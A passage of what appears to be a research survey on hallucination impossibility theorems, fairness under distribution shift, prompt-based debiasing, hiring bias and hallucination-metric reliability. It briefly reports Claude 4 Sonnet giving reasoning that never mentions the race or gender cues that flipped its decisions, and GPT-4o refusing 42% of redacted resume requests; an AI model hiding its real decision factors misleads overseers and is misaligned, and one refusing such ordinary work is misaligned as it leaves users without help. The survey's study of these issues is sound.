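For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues turned the reduction into a bound that uses the training data. Each question has one correct answer, and knowing the answers to other questions does not help. The training data contains no errors but may contain abstentions, and users ask the same mix of questions as the training data. For any training method, the following holds with at least 99% probability:

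err ≥ *s* − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *N* is the number of training samples, *s* is the share of them whose question is answered exactly once in the data, and |E| is the number of wrong answers to each question. Kalai and colleagues also proved that some efficient, calibrated method has an error rate close to *s*.

Suppose 20% of the samples are birthdays that appear once, each person has 364 possible wrong dates, and δ is zero. For a million samples, the square root is 1,000 and the natural logarithm is about 13.8, so the third term is (35 + 82.9)/1,000, or 0.118. The term for wrong dates is 2/364, or about 0.005. The bound is 0.2 − 0.005 − 0.118, or about 0.08.

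| Training samples | Lower bound for any calibrated model | Upper bound for the efficient method |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | none | 0.24 |
| 1 million | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| 100 million | 0.18 | 0.20 |

The lower bound rises because a larger sample gives a more reliable estimate of how many facts are missing, not because more data causes more errors. The example keeps the share of single appearances at 20%, but in practice that share may change as a dataset grows. Country capitals appear many times, so *s* is close to zero and the bound requires no errors. This fits the observation that models rarely get capitals wrong.

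Removing errors from the training text or adding examples of "I don't know" does not eliminate this bound, because the bound already assumes clean data and allows for abstentions. A calibrated model learns how often "I don't know" appears as the answer to a type of question, and the rest of the time it has to write some date, even for a person it has never seen. To avoid the bound, the model must abstain more often than that when it lacks the fact, or get the fact from another source.

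### Output beyond the training data

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, showed that even uncalibrated models cannot always avoid hallucination. They use "innovation" for the probability that a model writes a statement absent from its training data. Their theorems assume that true statements are rare among all possible statements and that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true.

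Suppose at most 1,000 statements are true and a million are unseen. The chance that any particular unseen statement is true is then at most one in 1,000, so a model that can write even one of them has at least a 99.9% probability of sometimes writing a falsehood. Das and Srivastava also bound how often this happens. In this example, at least 90% of the model's new output is false, with 99% probability. This holds whether the model spreads its output over many unseen statements, almost all of which are false, or concentrates on one, since it cannot pick out a true one.

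This result holds whether or not the model is calibrated, so giving up calibration reduces hallucination only if the model also writes fewer unseen statements. More training data is not enough either if the model keeps writing unseen statements at the same rate. The two remaining options are to keep the model to statements it has seen or to give it feedback on which of its new statements are true.

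The premise that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true is strong. In this framework, a fact is any statement that can occur in the source of the training data, regardless of its meaning. When a model correctly adds two numbers that never appeared together in its training data, it produces a new statement, but the rules of addition give grounds for choosing the right sum over the wrong ones. The theorem does not cover such cases, so it does not show that reasoning beyond the training data must produce falsehoods.

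Das and Srivastava also ran an experiment in which the premises probably did not hold. They trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews. They and four language models then judged whether the new texts could pass as reviews. The share of texts that failed this test closely tracked the share that were new. But models of this kind often write gibberish, so the result is weak evidence about current language models, whose new sentences are usually well formed. Das and Srivastava leave open whether the relationship holds for modern systems.

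### Validity against breadth

A model that only repeats its training data, or always gives the same safe answer, makes no errors but is of little use. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, asked whether a model can avoid errors and still cover everything it could correctly write. They represent the correct statements as an unknown, infinite set, which the model knows only to be one of a list of candidate sets. It receives random examples from the correct set and has to meet two conditions as their number grows:

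- Validity: everything the model can write belongs to the set.
- Breadth: the model can write every member of the set that it has not yet seen.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed that validity alone is always possible. Kalavasis and colleagues later proved that the two conditions conflict for most lists of candidates.

To see why, suppose the correct set contains either all integers or all integers from some lower limit upward, where the limit is zero or a negative integer. A model that writes ever larger positive integers is always valid, but breadth also requires it to determine how far down the set goes. If the lowest example so far is −40, the limit may be −40, or there may be no limit. No number of examples can rule out a limit at or below the lowest one seen. If there is no limit, a model that never goes below the lowest example will always leave out infinitely many correct numbers.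 A model that at some point decides there is no limit will be wrong if the limit is the lowest example it has seen.

The proof covers every model that writes one word or word fragment at a time, as today's language models do. Under mild conditions, the conflict remains even if the model may leave out any finite number of correct statements. But for any list of candidates, a model can both avoid hallucination and achieve full breadth if it also receives incorrect statements labeled as such. In the example, labeling −41 as incorrect would show that a limit exists. Kalavasis and colleagues see this as a reason to train models on human feedback, which can include such labels.

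Under the theorem's strict standard, a model fails if it has any chance of writing a wrong statement or if it leaves out a single correct one. Later algorithms for the same problem eventually stop making errors and still cover half of the correct statements, the most any method can guarantee when an opponent chooses the order of the examples. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*, by Ganju, McVoy and colleagues (2026), adds that this coverage may come too late to be useful. They rank statements by preference, for example with simpler ones first, and count a statement only if the model writes it before a deadline that depends on its rank.

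For some lists of candidate sets, a model that eventually stops making errors cannot be guaranteed to produce any fixed share of the top-ranked statements on time, however late the deadlines are. The opponent can show examples from a small candidate set for so long that a cautious model stays within it, even though the correct set is much larger. To meet the deadlines, the model has to produce statements outside the small set, which are errors if the small set is the correct one.

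A model that keeps making errors, but at a rate that shrinks toward zero, can produce half of the statements on time, which is impossible in this setting if no errors are allowed. The deadlines must grow faster than in proportion to rank. For example, if the hundredth statement is due at step 10,000 and the thousandth at step 1,000,000, the error rate can fall by a factor of about ten between those two steps, but not much faster.

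### Errors on infinitely many inputs

Another group of theorems applies to every possible program, whatever its training. In 2024, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli published an argument from computability theory, the study of what computers can calculate in principle. Suzuki, He and colleagues proved a stronger version in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), showing that for some assignment of correct answers to questions, every language model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

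One way to build such an assignment is to number all possible programs and all possible questions. The correct answer to question 1 can be any answer that program 1 does not give. The correct answer to question 2 can be any that neither program 1 nor program 2 gives, and so on. Program 50 is then wrong on question 50 and every later one. Every language model that runs on a computer and always gives the same answer to the same question is one of these programs, so it too is wrong on every question from its own number onward.

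This proves that such an assignment exists, but the answers to the questions people really ask need not resemble it. The proof also depends on treating "I don't know" as an unacceptable answer to infinitely many questions. One of the programs always replies "I don't know", so if that reply were always acceptable, the program would never hallucinate and the theorem would fail.

Suzuki and colleagues object that errors on infinitely many questions can still be very rare. If question 1 comes up half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, and each later question half as often as the one before, then a model that answers the first twenty questions correctly and every later one incorrectly will be wrong about once in a million times. Suzuki and colleagues proved that, with enough correct training data, a suitable method can make the probability of hallucination as small as desired, whatever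 the correct answers are.

The proof by Suzuki and colleagues uses a program that memorizes every question and answer in the training data and returns an empty response to anything else. This works because questions beyond some length are rare, and a large enough dataset will contain nearly all the shorter questions that have a real chance of coming up. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings of just 20 characters, and the guarantee for questions up to that length requires even more examples. Suzuki and colleagues show that no method can do much better without assumptions about the structure of language. Their program, which they do not propose for practical use, shows only that the computability argument cannot account for the errors people see, which must come from the data or the training method.

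Their result is compatible with Kalai and Vempala's bound. As the data from a fixed source grows, fewer of the likely facts are missing, so the lower bound on hallucination falls. But the guarantee requires users to ask questions with the same frequencies as in the training data. If they start asking longer or different questions, inputs that had a negligible probability may become common, and the same model could be wrong most of the time.

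### Conflicts between the parts of a model

The theorems above treat the model as a single unit. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, looks for a conflict among its parts. The version revised in July 2026 describes these parts, such as the attention heads that select which earlier words to use, as bidders in an auction who compete to shape the answer. Each part receives a credit or a charge for its influence. Karpowicz defines four properties of an ideal answer:

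- Truthfulness: each part does best by reporting accurately what it knows, whatever the others report.
- Information conservation: the credits and charges add up to zero. Karpowicz uses this balance to represent an answer with no more confidence than its parts supplied.
- Participation: no part with relevant knowledge loses by contributing.
- Optimality: the answer is the best one that the available knowledge supports.

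According to the first of three impossibility theorems, the four properties cannot all hold when the parts compete over a fact that they all store, such as a drug warning held in several attention heads. Truthfulness and optimality determine the payments except for one adjustment per part, which may depend only on the other parts' reports. In a simple case with two parts, the payments balance only if the two adjustments add up to the value of the answer.

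Suppose each fact is worth 1. If the two parts know different facts, the answer is worth 1 when one part reports and 2 when both do, so adjustments of 1 per report add up to the answer's value. If both parts know the same fact, the answer is worth 1 whether one or both report. The adjustments must still add 1 when either part reports alone, so they total 2 when both report, which is 1 more than the answer is worth.

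According to Karpowicz, this conflict disappears if the parts hold separate facts, or if a single available response can express the whole truth. It also disappears if honesty has to be advantageous only on average, instead of in every possible case. The proof does not use participation, so the conflict is among the other three properties.

In the second theorem, each part assigns a probability to the next word, and the model averages these probabilities. The conflict arises when the parts assign different probabilities to the word that actually comes next. Suppose one part gives that word a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1. A standard penalty for predictions is the negative logarithm of the probability, which is 0.11 for the first part and 2.30 for the second, or 1.20 on average. The average probability is 0.5, which has a penalty of 0.69. Karpowicz treats the difference of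 0.51 as confidence that the parts did not supply. If both parts had given the word a probability of 0.5, the difference would have been zero.

The third theorem concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer adds up scores from its parts, then converts the totals into probabilities. Under the accounting rule Karpowicz chose, the gap is always positive, even without disagreement. But its size depends on how an analyst divides the model into parts, and changing that division doesn't change the model's output.

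A measure that can change while the answer stays the same cannot determine whether the answer is false. Karpowicz acknowledges that the theorems establish excess confidence under the chosen accounting rules, and that an answer with excess confidence may still be true. Despite the paper's title, the theorems do not set a minimum rate of factual errors.

One of Karpowicz's examples illustrates the difference. A model has information about two countries' negotiations over a trade agreement, but not about the outcome. It can report the information it has and add that it has none about the outcome. Karpowicz objects that a user may find this response unsatisfying, but the response contains no false statement and omits none of the model's information.

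### How the theorems compare with those on fairness

Many premises of the hallucination theorems describe model behavior that a developer can change. They assume that the model is calibrated, that it goes beyond its training data without feedback, or that it has no other source of facts. The fairness theorems of Kleinberg and colleagues and of Chouldechova instead depend on base rates that a developer cannot change, so the usual response is to relax one of the fairness criteria.

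Suppose a model faces 100 questions about birthdays and has never seen 20 of the answers. It can abstain on those 20 if it recognizes that it doesn't know them, and with access to a reliable register of births, it can answer all 100. Neither option violates a theorem, but abstaining leaves some users without an answer, and looking facts up makes the answers depend on the quality of the source. Giving up calibration by other means makes the model's probabilities a less reliable guide to how often it is right.

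Some of these theorems show that two desirable properties conflict, as the fairness theorems do. Kalavasis and colleagues show that, under their premises, a model cannot have both validity and breadth. But no theorem in this group shows that reducing one kind of hallucination must increase another. The lower bound on hallucinations about birthdays depends on how many birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, and fixing invented paper titles does not raise it.

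The same is true of factuality and source faithfulness. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model must add unsupported statements to a summary, since a program that can check the summary against the document can discard faulty versions. Karpowicz points out that checking whether evidence supports an answer requires only the answer and the evidence. The two goals do conflict in cases like the one-word answer about the Saudi capital, but that conflict does not depend on any of these theorems. If training a model to follow documents makes it less accurate when the user asks for the truth, none of these theorems shows that the loss was necessary.

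## Debiasing that stops working when the data change

The same model can treat two groups equally at one site and unequally at another. Most fairness criteria compare rates within a population, so the result depends on who is in that population as well as the model.

### One model at two hospitals

Suppose a model flags patients who may have a disease. At the first hospital, half of group A and half of group B have it. In both groups, the model misses 20% of the sick patients and wrongly flags 20% of the healthy ones. The second hospital is the same, except that only 20% of group B have the disease. For 1,000 patients in each group, the counts are:

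| | Group A, both hospitals | Group B, first hospital | Group B, second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick patients | 500 | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 400 | 400 | 160 |
| Wrong flags | 100 | 100 | 160 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Share of patients with a flag | 50% | 50% | 32% |

The two groups have equal error rates at both hospitals, so checking only those rates would reveal no problem. But at the second hospital, a flag is right 80% of the time for group A and 50% for group B, so predictive parity fails. The groups' selection rates also differ there.

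Chouldechova's identity makes the drop to 50% unavoidable while the error rates stay the same. Raising the figure back to 80% would require unequal error rates between the groups. A more accurate model would leave a smaller gap. If both error rates were 5% in both groups, flags at the second hospital would be right 95% of the time for group A and 83% for group B.

### How the data can change

In this example, only the frequency of the disease changes. A new site may also have groups of different sizes, but if nothing else changes, the rates within each group stay the same and every comparison between groups still holds. The comparisons can fail when the patients within a group differ from those at the original site. Suppose a model detects 90% of severe cases and 70% of mild ones. If half the sick patients in each group have severe disease, the model detects 80% of sick patients in both groups.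 At a clinic where only 10% of group B's sick patients have severe disease, it detects 72% of them, and the error rates are no longer equal.

The relationship between the features and the outcome may also change. For example, healthy lungs may look on a new scanner the way diseased lungs looked on the old one. If one group gets more of its scans on the new scanner, its false positive rate will rise more than other groups' rates.

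Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, give conditions under which a fairness gap stays the same. A gap in selection rates carries over if each group's features have the same distribution at both sites. A gap in error rates carries over if this is true of the sick members of each group, and also of the healthy members. The following table applies these conditions and adds predictive parity:

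| What changes between sites | Equal selection rates | Equal error rates | Predictive parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the size of each group | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Which members of a group come, with the same risk for the same features | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |
| How often the outcome occurs in a group, with sick and healthy members looking as before | Can fail | Holds | Can fail |
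| How features relate to the outcome | Can fail if the mix of features also changes | Can fail | Can fail |

Calibration is more robust in the second row, because a score that equals the exact risk for every combination of features stays calibrated when the mix of people changes. Real sites often differ in several of these ways at once, and then no criterion is guaranteed to hold.

### Features that are fair for every later task

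Developers want to remove bias once, before they know where the data will be used. They can try replacing people's records with fair features, which an earlier section covered for a single population. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, proved that no useful set of features can guarantee fairness for every later task. They count features as fair only if every rule that someone could build on them is fair, including a rule designed to discriminate.

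No lending rule that accepts some people and rejects others can guarantee equal selection rates across two groups at every branch. Such a rule always accepts some member of one group and rejects some member of the other. At a branch where all applicants from the first group resemble the accepted person and all applicants from the second resemble the rejected one, the rule accepts everyone in one group and nobody in the other. Only features that are identical for everyone prevent this, and they are useless for prediction. A similar argument applies to equal error rates.

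Such extreme populations are rare, but Lechner and colleagues also proved a theorem about just two tasks in one population. It has these premises:

- The same people appear in both tasks, but the correct answers differ for some of them.
- In at least one task, the two groups have different base rates.
- The features contain enough information to predict both outcomes perfectly.

Some rule based on the features then has error rates that differ between groups in at least one of the tasks. For example, suppose the features reveal exactly who will repay a loan and who will need surgery. A lender could use the surgery prediction to decide on loans, and a hospital could use the repayment prediction to schedule surgery. Both rules can have equal error rates across groups only if the groups have the same repayment and surgery rates. The theorem needs an exception that its published statement omits.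 If the tasks are exact opposites, such as predicting who will repay and who will default, features that reveal only this outcome are fair for both.

No method can produce features with such a guarantee unless the designer knows more about their later use. Lechner and colleagues point out that most papers reporting success measured fairness on the same population that the designer's data came from. They also proved that adding the same feature can make one set of features fairer and another less fair. For instance, deleting postcodes might improve fairness with one dataset and reduce it with another.

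Weaker guarantees are possible. *Fair Representation* (2021) offers approximate fairness for unknown tasks, and the guarantee becomes exact only when the groups have equal base rates. *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2022) limits how far the new population may differ from the old one. Within that limit, it gives an upper bound on a model's error in any population where the groups have equal base rates. If the error stays below 5% for every combination of group and outcome, the gaps in selection rates and error rates stay below 5 percentage points. This guarantee does not cover the second hospital in the example, because its base rates are 50% and 20%.

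### Medical models at new hospitals

Fairness can carry over to new data even without a guarantee, and experiments are needed to learn how often it does. Schrouff and colleagues trained a model to recognize skin conditions from 12,024 cases in a US telemedicine service and tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. They counted an answer as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three. The largest gap in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage points in the US and 12.86 in Colombia.

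To find out why, they compared the patients, conditions and images at the two sites, adjusting each comparison for factors that could explain the difference. The Colombian patients were older, some conditions were more or less common there among patients of the same age and sex, and the photographs differed. For example, among older women with one type of growth, the median case had five photographs in Colombia and three in the US.

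In a second experiment, they tested a fix on a model that predicted which intensive care patients would stay longer than three days. They trained the model on patients in the general units of a Boston hospital and tested it in the same hospital's cardiac units, where the largest accuracy gap between age groups was also about 7 points. Adjusting the predictions to equalize error rates across ages cut the gap to 0.8 points in the general units but raised it to 11.4 points in the cardiac units.

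One possible reason is that, before debiasing, patients aged 45 to 64 were at a disadvantage in the general units but at an advantage in the cardiac units. A correction that helps them in the general units could therefore widen the gap in the cardiac units. The model also had no record of why each patient was in intensive care, and that reason affects both the measurements and the length of the stay.

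Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested fairness methods on a larger scale. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on five other collections from the US, Spain and Vietnam. The methods worked well on the Boston data. Standard models for detecting an enlarged heart had a 20-point gap in the rate of missed cases between the oldest and youngest patients, and some methods closed it with little loss of accuracy.

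The researchers then checked whether the models that were fairer in Boston were also fairer elsewhere, using 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a patient attribute, such as age or race. The correlation was positive and at least moderate in eight combinations, weakly positive in three and negative in five. For fluid around the lungs and age, it was 0.98. For collapsed lungs and sex and race combined, it was −0.50, so models with a smaller fairness gap in Boston tended to have a larger one elsewhere.

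A change in the data can create a gap between groups by harming one more than another. One model, trained on X-rays from Stanford, wrongly labeled sick men and sick women as healthy at almost the same rate on Stanford data. On data from Boston, this error rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women.

Some choices did hold up better. Yang and colleagues compared ways to pick a model without seeing data from the new hospital, using 42 test settings. Picking the model whose internal features carried the least information about patients' demographics led to smaller fairness gaps elsewhere than picking the model with the smallest gap in Boston. Among the training methods, DANN did best on average. It trains a model so that a second network cannot recover a patient's group from the model's features.

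A plausible explanation is that the link between group and disease varies from one hospital to another, so a model that relies on this link less is less affected when it changes. An average improvement over 42 settings is compatible with the theorem of Lechner and colleagues, because it is much weaker than a guarantee for every task.

Adding training data can also help. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) used image generators to create more examples of groups and conditions that were rare in the original data, which improved fairness under shift. *FairGen* (2026), a later method of this kind, reports competitive accuracy on three outside datasets, but its images improved some fairness measures while worsening others.

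A hospital may not need a new model to reduce racial differences in false alarms. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) examined 117 chest X-ray models at two hospitals that recorded patients' race. No model showed a significant difference between races in how well it ranked patients with a finding above patients without it. But when a single cutoff turned the scores into decisions, false positive rates differed significantly between races in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other, with median gaps of 12 and 6 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding.

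The same pattern appeared in models whose image encoders were trained on racially balanced data. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore suggest examining the cutoff for each group before retraining, although they did not test whether new cutoffs would remove the gaps. The gaps differed between the two hospitals, so a cutoff that suits one may not suit the other, and each hospital would need to set cutoffs using its own data.

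### Bias that survives a prompt

In 2021, Jin and colleagues (a different group from the one behind *When Context Misleads*) found that bias in a general language model persists when someone adapts the model to a particular task, and that removing the bias beforehand can make the adapted model fairer. Other studies of the period found little connection between bias before and after adaptation, perhaps because they measured it differently at the two stages. Such measures often disagree, as Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) also found in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*. Most of this work was on fine-tuning older models that fill in missing words.

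In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) studied newer models and prompts, using the same measure throughout. They gave four open models sentences that each mention two occupations and a pronoun, and asked which person the pronoun referred to. In some sentences, the grammar allows either answer. They measured the bias for an occupation as the difference between how often a model chose it when the pronoun was male and when it was female.

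Sivakumar and colleagues compared models' gender biases for 40 occupations when the models continued a text and when they followed a task prompt. The correlation was at least 0.94 in every model, so occupations with a strong male or female bias in one case had a similar bias in the other. They call this bias transfer, so transfer is an undesirable result in their paper.

The size of the bias can change even when the correlation is high. If a prompt halved the bias for every occupation, the correlation would be exactly 1. In Llama 3 70B, a task prompt with no anti-bias instruction reduced the average bias from 22% to 10%, while the correlation was still 0.94.

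The prompts intended to remove bias had uneven effects. In Llama 3 8B, an instruction to avoid bias lowered the average from 27.8% to 25.8%, and two methods that asked the model to reconsider its answer raised it to between 29.0% and 29.6%. The most effective method first put the question with neutral placeholders and then with the original words. Another reversed the stereotypes, for example by telling the model that all flutists are men and all drummers are women. The table gives the correlation with the model's original biases:

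| Prompt | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Mistral 7B | Falcon 40B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Neutral placeholders | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Reversed stereotypes | −0.62 | −0.80 | −0.56 | 0.87 |

With placeholders, the average bias in Llama 3 8B fell to 5.7%, and accuracy on the unambiguous sentences fell from 94.9% to 90.3%. The same method barely changed the pattern of bias in Mistral and Falcon. The negative numbers in the last row mean that the prompt reversed many biases. With this prompt, Llama 3 8B still had an average bias of 18.1%, and it had become better at sentences that contradict a stereotype than at those that match one.

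No prompt tested worked consistently across models, tasks and groups of people, though an untested one might. Sivakumar and colleagues conclude that developers should reduce bias in the underlying model before anyone prompts it.

### Anti-bias instructions in hiring

Earlier studies of hiring found that telling a model to disregard race and gender removed nearly all bias when it judged otherwise identical candidates. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, confirmed this with a simple prompt, then added details a real employer might include. They used real resumes for information technology jobs, changed the names to suggest a different race or gender, and compared how often each model recommended an interview.

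With the simple prompt and anti-bias instructions, the gap between Black and white candidates was 2 percentage points or less in four open models. When the prompt kept the same instructions but added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose to 11 points. The company details produced gaps of 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash when the models answered only yes or no.

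Small changes could remove the bias and bring it back. When the commercial models wrote out their reasoning before answering, the company details no longer produced a measurable gap. The gap returned when Karvonen and Marks added to the prompt that only the top 10% of candidates should get an interview. Whenever bias appeared, it favored Black over white candidates and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity on the careers page caused the bias, but the gaps were about as large after they deleted that language.

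The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. In one test, changing the name reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 resumes, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. This is a failure of reasoning faithfulness, so an employer who reads the explanations may not notice the bias.

Karvonen and Marks then tried a fix inside the open models. For race, they averaged a model's activations over texts about Black people and over texts about white people. The difference between the averages, after rescaling, gives a direction *u* of length 1. At each step of processing, they changed the activations *v* to

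*v*′ = *v* − (⟨*v*, *u*⟩ − *b*)*u*

where ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ is the position of *v* along the direction, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. If those averages are 3 and 1, for example, the midpoint is 2, and the formula moves every activation to 2 along this direction without changing it in any other. The model can then no longer use the position to distinguish the groups. They did the same for gender.

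This edit kept the gaps below 2.5 points in every setting tested, and usually below 1. It had to transfer to do this, because its directions came from short artificial scenarios and were applied to real resumes. It even worked when the resumes had no names and the only clue to race was membership in a college's alumni group. The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, by less than half a point for two models, but by 1.1 points for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B.

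Editing activations is not reliable in itself. Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier edit by Nguyen and Tan that removed about half of the racial bias in two smaller models but generalized poorly to prompts with a different format. When Karvonen and Marks tried a simpler version of their own edit, which set the position to zero instead of the midpoint, the Gemma-3 models could no longer give valid answers.

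Removing the name before the model sees the resume is easier, and it works with commercial models whose activations users cannot access. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, compared this method with giving the model an instruction, using a Japanese setting. They converted 60 resumes to the standard Japanese format, paired each with 12 male and 12 female names, and had five models score the candidates from 1 to 10. Candidates with female names scored 0.16 points higher on average.

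An instruction in Japanese to disregard the name and gender made little difference. In GPT-4o, the standardized effect of gender fell from 0.38 to 0.29, and in Llama 3.3 70B it rose from 0.07 to 0.13. Replacing each name with a placeholder removed nearly all of the effect, because the two versions of each resume were then identical. But GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests with placeholders, apparently because they triggered its content filter. Redaction also leaves other clues, such as the colleges in Karvonen and Marks's resumes.

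Changing the model can also undo a fix. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports a test of 14 models, each on 24,024 pairs of applications. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favored names common among white Americans by 2.12 percentage points, but the bias reversed in later models. If an employer had offset the older model's bias by adding a fixed bonus to Black candidates' scores, keeping that bonus would worsen a newer model's bias.

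### What arithmetic forces and what a better method can repair

Each pair of resumes in the hiring tests differs only in a clue to race or gender, and a model is fair if it makes the same decision on both. This criterion doesn't depend on base rates, and a model can always meet it by ignoring the clue. Fairness was therefore achievable in the settings where the anti-bias instructions failed. The instructions fit the definition of a brittle method because another fix succeeded in those same settings.

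The failure in the cardiac units is less clear-cut. Equal error rates are a single criterion, and a developer with enough data from those units could probably have come much closer to meeting it. Without that data, a developer could not have known which correction the cardiac patients needed. Better methods such as DANN can make success at an unknown site more likely, but the theorem of Lechner and colleagues rules out a guarantee for every site.

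The drop from 80% to 50% at the second hospital follows arithmetically from the model's error rates. The same arithmetic applies to hiring if an employer wants more than equal treatment of identical resumes. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and 500 in the first group and 200 in the second are qualified. A model that ignores race and judges everyone correctly will select 500 people from the first group and 200 from the second. To select equal numbers, the employer must reject qualified applicants, accept unqualified ones or do both, which means making at least 300 wrong decisions.

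## Experiments that improve one measure and check the others

In the hospital and hiring studies, the people or the prompt changed. Other experiments keep the model and the data the same and vary only the measure. Researchers train or edit a model to do better on one measure, then score it on several others, using questions from the same source before and after the change. If the target score rises and another score falls, a change in the data cannot explain the difference. The two scores may measure different things, the training may have raised the target score in an unhelpful way, or the two goals may conflict.

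A loss on the second measure does not prove that the two measures conflict, because another method might have avoided the loss. A single trained model that improves on both, as CANOE did, shows that they can rise together.

### The same answers under different measures

In the simplest version of the experiment, researchers score the same answers twice without changing the model. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, collected answers to 300 questions from three small open models, 900 answers in all. Each question came with a short reference answer. An annotator marked every answer that contradicted the reference or contained a false claim, and could consult other sources when the reference was not enough. A second annotator independently labeled a third of the answers. The two annotators' agreement was 0.81 on Cohen's kappa,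 where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Seven language models then did the same job under different prompts. One prompt asked whether the reference supported the answer, and another asked whether the answer was factually correct. An answer with a true detail that the reference lacks fails the first test and passes the second. The table gives four judges' agreement with the annotator on the 300 answers by Mistral-7B:

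| Judge | Prompt about support | Prompt about truth |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.28 | 0.22 |

GPT-5.4 labeled 297 of the 300 answers as hallucinations with the prompt about support and 176 with the prompt about truth, while the annotator labeled 153. The judge and the answers were the same, so the change must come from the prompt. A control experiment with GPT-5-mini showed that the prompt's criterion mattered, rather than its length or structure. Claude Opus 4.7 hardly changed its labels, perhaps because it applied the support criterion more leniently, so a judge's ability does not determine which criterion it applies. Llama-3-8B did worse with the prompt about truth because it missed most of the real errors.

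Valjakka and colleagues also deleted the extra details from answers they had tested with the prompt about support. The share of acceptable answers that the judge wrongly marked as hallucinations fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. A fix that only shortened answers could therefore appear to greatly reduce hallucination on this measure.

Many studies use simpler programs to label answers. Labels based on word overlap with the reference had an agreement score of 0.35 to 0.47 with the annotator's labels, depending on which model wrote the answers. A program that checks whether the reference implies the answer scored at most 0.05, and nearly all its errors were false alarms.

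*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared six types of metric on four datasets, using 37 models. Most pairs of metrics correlated weakly or not at all. Agreement with people's labels also depended on the dataset. Critic, a program trained to find unsupported statements in conversations, scored 0.83 on one set of conversations and 0.49 on another, where guessing would score between 0.50 and 0.56. GPT-4 was the most reliable judge, with an average of 0.74. Two other metrics labeled every response in two datasets a hallucination, and they looked accurate because most of the responses were.

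The choice of metric can reverse a comparison between models. Some Gemma models often declined to answer, which gave them low scores for similarity to the source text but high scores from Critic and GPT-4.

Even with an agreed label, a single hallucination rate can combine errors that need different fixes. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) repeated questions that a model had answered incorrectly, changing the wording, instructions and decoding settings. If any version produced the right answer, the model had the knowledge, and the error depended on how the question was asked. If every version produced a confident wrong answer, the model probably lacked the knowledge or couldn't access it. Kim and colleagues tested 14 existing methods on two models. The seven that rely on signs of uncertainty corrected about 30% of the prompt-dependent errors they detected,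 but only 2% to 4% of the persistent ones.

Suppose such a method detects 100 errors. If 80 depend on the prompt, it corrects about 25 of the 100, and if only 20 do, it corrects about 8. Someone who saw only the totals might conclude the method is brittle, even though it corrects the same share of each type of error in both cases. To correct more of the persistent errors, a developer probably has to supply knowledge. Methods that use outside sources corrected about 20% of them.

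The uncertainty-based methods also gave their highest average hallucination score, 0.61, to responses in which the model admitted doubt. Persistent errors scored 0.54 and prompt-dependent ones 0.43. In an audit of 91 papers on hallucination, Kim and colleagues found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Two fixes reported to lower hallucination may therefore have reduced different things.

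### Six tests of reasoning faithfulness

Disagreement about fixed answers does not show what happens when a developer trains a model for one of the measures. Sun, Wang and colleagues studied this for reasoning faithfulness in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. Nobody can observe directly what determined a model's answer, so researchers use indirect tests. Four of the six in this study alter the written reasoning and measure the effect on the probability of the original answer:

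- Early Answering cuts the reasoning short. If the model needed the missing part, its answer should become less probable.
- Filler Token replaces the reasoning with dots, which should have the same effect.
- Adding Mistake puts an error into the reasoning and lets the model continue from there. The answer should again become less probable.
- Paraphrasing rewords the first part of the reasoning and lets the model continue. Here the answer should stay the same.

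The fifth, CC-SHAP, estimates how much each word of the question contributed to the answer and to the reasoning, then compares the two patterns. These five tests are called contextual because they work with the text the model reads and writes. The sixth is parametric, meaning it changes the model's weights. It trains the model to forget the content of one reasoning step at a time and counts the steps that change the answer when forgotten.

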